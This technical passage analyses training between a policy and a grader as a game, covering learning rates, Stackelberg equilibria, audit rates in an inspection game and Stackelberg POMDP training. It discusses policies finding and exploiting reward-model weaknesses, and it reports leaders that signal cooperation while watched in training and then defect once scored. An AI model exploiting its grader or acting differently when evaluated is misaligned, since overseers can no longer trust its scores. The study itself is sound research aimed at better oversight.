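$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{2x-5y}{\gamma},\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=5x-2y.$$

The matrix of coefficients has trace $2/\gamma-2$ and determinant $21/\gamma$. The origin attracts nearby points when the trace is negative and the determinant positive, which here requires $\gamma>1$. If $x$ is the policy and $y$ the grader, the grader has to learn faster than the policy. Jin and colleagues proved that, as $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the points where training can settle are exactly the local minimax points, except in degenerate cases where the second player's payoff is flat. Consistent with this result, Formenti and colleagues found that raising the follower's learning rate relative to the leader's made their language model training more stable.

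In the exceptional cases, training can fail to settle on a solution. In the game $0.2xy-\cos y$, with $y$ between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$, the first player's best choice is $x=0$, where the second player has two equally good replies, $\pi$ and $-\pi$. Against either reply, the first player's gradient has magnitude about 0.63, so a gradient step moves $x$ away from 0. If the second player keeps switching to its best reply, $x$ moves back and forth across 0 without settling. The length game is degenerate in a different way, because its payoff has no curvature in $y$. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, conclude that gradient methods often fail in degenerate cases and that such games need new algorithms or new solution concepts.

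### When does the slower player lead?

In a zero-sum game, the player that learns more slowly is in effect the Stackelberg leader. Once the follower has best-responded, a small change in the follower's strategy no longer affects either player's payoff, so the leader's ordinary gradient points in the right direction.

In a general-sum game, the leader's payoff can still change with the follower's reply, so Fiez and colleagues add a term to the leader's gradient to account for that reply, like the steering term in iterative RLHF. They prove that, in zero-sum games, the only stable points of this process are local Stackelberg equilibria, and that it removes the rotation that causes cycling. For general-sum games, such as one between a policy and an accurate grader, they guarantee only that the process converges to some stable point when the follower also learns by gradient steps.

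In the inspection game, a slow grader that ignores the added term audits too little. Suppose developers retrain the policy fully after every small change to the audit rate $p$, with a KL penalty of $\tau=0.2$ and a reference policy that exploits half the time. If the policy exploits with probability $q$, the grader's ordinary gradient is $2q-1$. This is negative when the policy exploits less than half the time, because auditing honest work lowers the grader's payoff. The grader therefore keeps cutting its audits until the policy exploits half the time, and it ends with the Nash payoff of 2.00. With the added term, which accounts for the audit rate's effect on the policy, it would have stopped at an audit rate of 82% and a payoff of 3.09.

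### Training a leader on the right target

*Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Brero and colleagues, 2026) shows how reinforcement learning can include the missing term. Each of the leader's training episodes has two phases. In the first, the follower learns how to respond by querying the leader's policy. In the second, the two play a new game. The leader receives reward only in the second phase, but the algorithm also credits the leader's answers from the first, since they affected what the follower learned.

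In the simplest test, the leader chooses 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The follower sees this choice and copies it. The leader then chooses again and earns twice the follower's number minus its own second choice, which averages $p$, so it should always choose 1. Training raised the leader's average payoff to 0.989 when it credited both choices, but lowered it to 0.011 when it credited only the second, because choosing 1 the second time only reduces the payoff.

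Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023), in *Oracles & Followers*, proved that two standard algorithms, Q-learning and policy gradients, can fail completely if the follower best-responds before the leader's episode begins. In their example, the leader should threaten to retaliate against defection. Once the threat works, the follower never defects, so the leader gets no feedback on what the threat achieves. Similarly, a grader whose audits deter every exploit gets no feedback on what the audits achieve.

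A leader can also learn the wrong target if it earns reward while the follower is still adapting. Gerstgrasser and colleagues demonstrate this with a coordination game, in which the leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays A** | 2, 0.001 | 0, 0 |
| **Leader plays B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The leader should commit to A, because the follower's best response is then also A. But the follower gains only 0.001 by choosing A, so it learns this response slowly, while it learns to match B quickly. When the leader was rewarded only for the final game, played after the follower had trained for ten episodes, the leader found A in all 25 runs. When its reward also included those ten episodes, it found A in only 5 runs and chose B in the rest. With a penalty of 5 for failing to coordinate, it never found A.

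The same mistake could lead designers to choose a grader whose exploits are slow to find. Suppose they score graders in the inspection game by their average payoff over ten rounds of training, and the policy starts out honest. A grader that never audits earns 4 in each honest round. If the policy discovers the exploit only in the last round, the grader averages 3.6, which is more than the 3.49 from auditing 51% of the time. After training, the first grader earns 0 and the second still earns 3.49. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that designers who care about the adaptation period can legitimately optimize for early rewards, but a developer who will deploy the final policy usually cares more about payoffs after training.

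The leader must also behave the same way in both phases. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, leaders that could tell the phases apart learned to signal cooperation while the follower was adapting and then defect in the scored game. They earned 0 per round, compared with −0.8 for leaders that couldn't tell the phases apart. The higher score doesn't show what a leader can earn through commitment, because the follower had adapted to a strategy that the leader didn't play in the scored game.

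The main obstacle to training graders this way is the compute it requires. In one of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, a simulated marketplace, each training run for the leader required 20,000 training runs for the sellers that followed it. For a language model, every one of those would be a full round of reinforcement learning. Reusing the previous follower would take less compute, but Gerstgrasser and Parkes found that it can trap both players at the follower's preferred outcome. They propose training a follower in advance to respond to any leader, given the leader's answers to a few fixed questions. Five questions completely describe the leader in their repeated matrix games, but a few questions can't completely describe a reward model.

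### How graders differ from discriminators

A discriminator always has real data to compare with, and its training labels are always right because developers know which examples the generator made. A grader of new mathematics or untried designs may have no example of the right answer. Its labels then come from people or models that can be wrong, and a grader with more capacity can reproduce their mistakes more exactly. Adversarial imitation learning still compares the policy with real examples, but designers usually want a policy that outperforms its demonstrations.

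The two kinds of training also use different information. A GAN passes the discriminator's gradient back through each generated image, so the generator learns how to change every pixel. A policy receives one number per sampled response and estimates its gradient from

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)]=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

On average, this estimate equals the gradient the theory assumes, so the spiral and the conditions on learning rates still describe a policy's average path when steps are small. But the estimate is noisy, and responses the policy never samples have no effect on it. By contrast, a discriminator's gradient can move a generator towards outputs it has never produced. A policy has to sample an exploit by chance before it can learn to use it, which delays exploitation but leaves the reward just as exploitable.

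In one respect, equilibria are easier to guarantee for policies than for Farnia and Ozdaglar's generators. A policy can mix responses to a single prompt in any proportions, so the minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium in Nash learning. The generators could not mix, but if the one in the example could draw its mean at random from a normal distribution with variance 3, it would reproduce the real data exactly and the game would have a Nash equilibrium. However, a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it can't choose the mixture for each prompt independently, and the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it.
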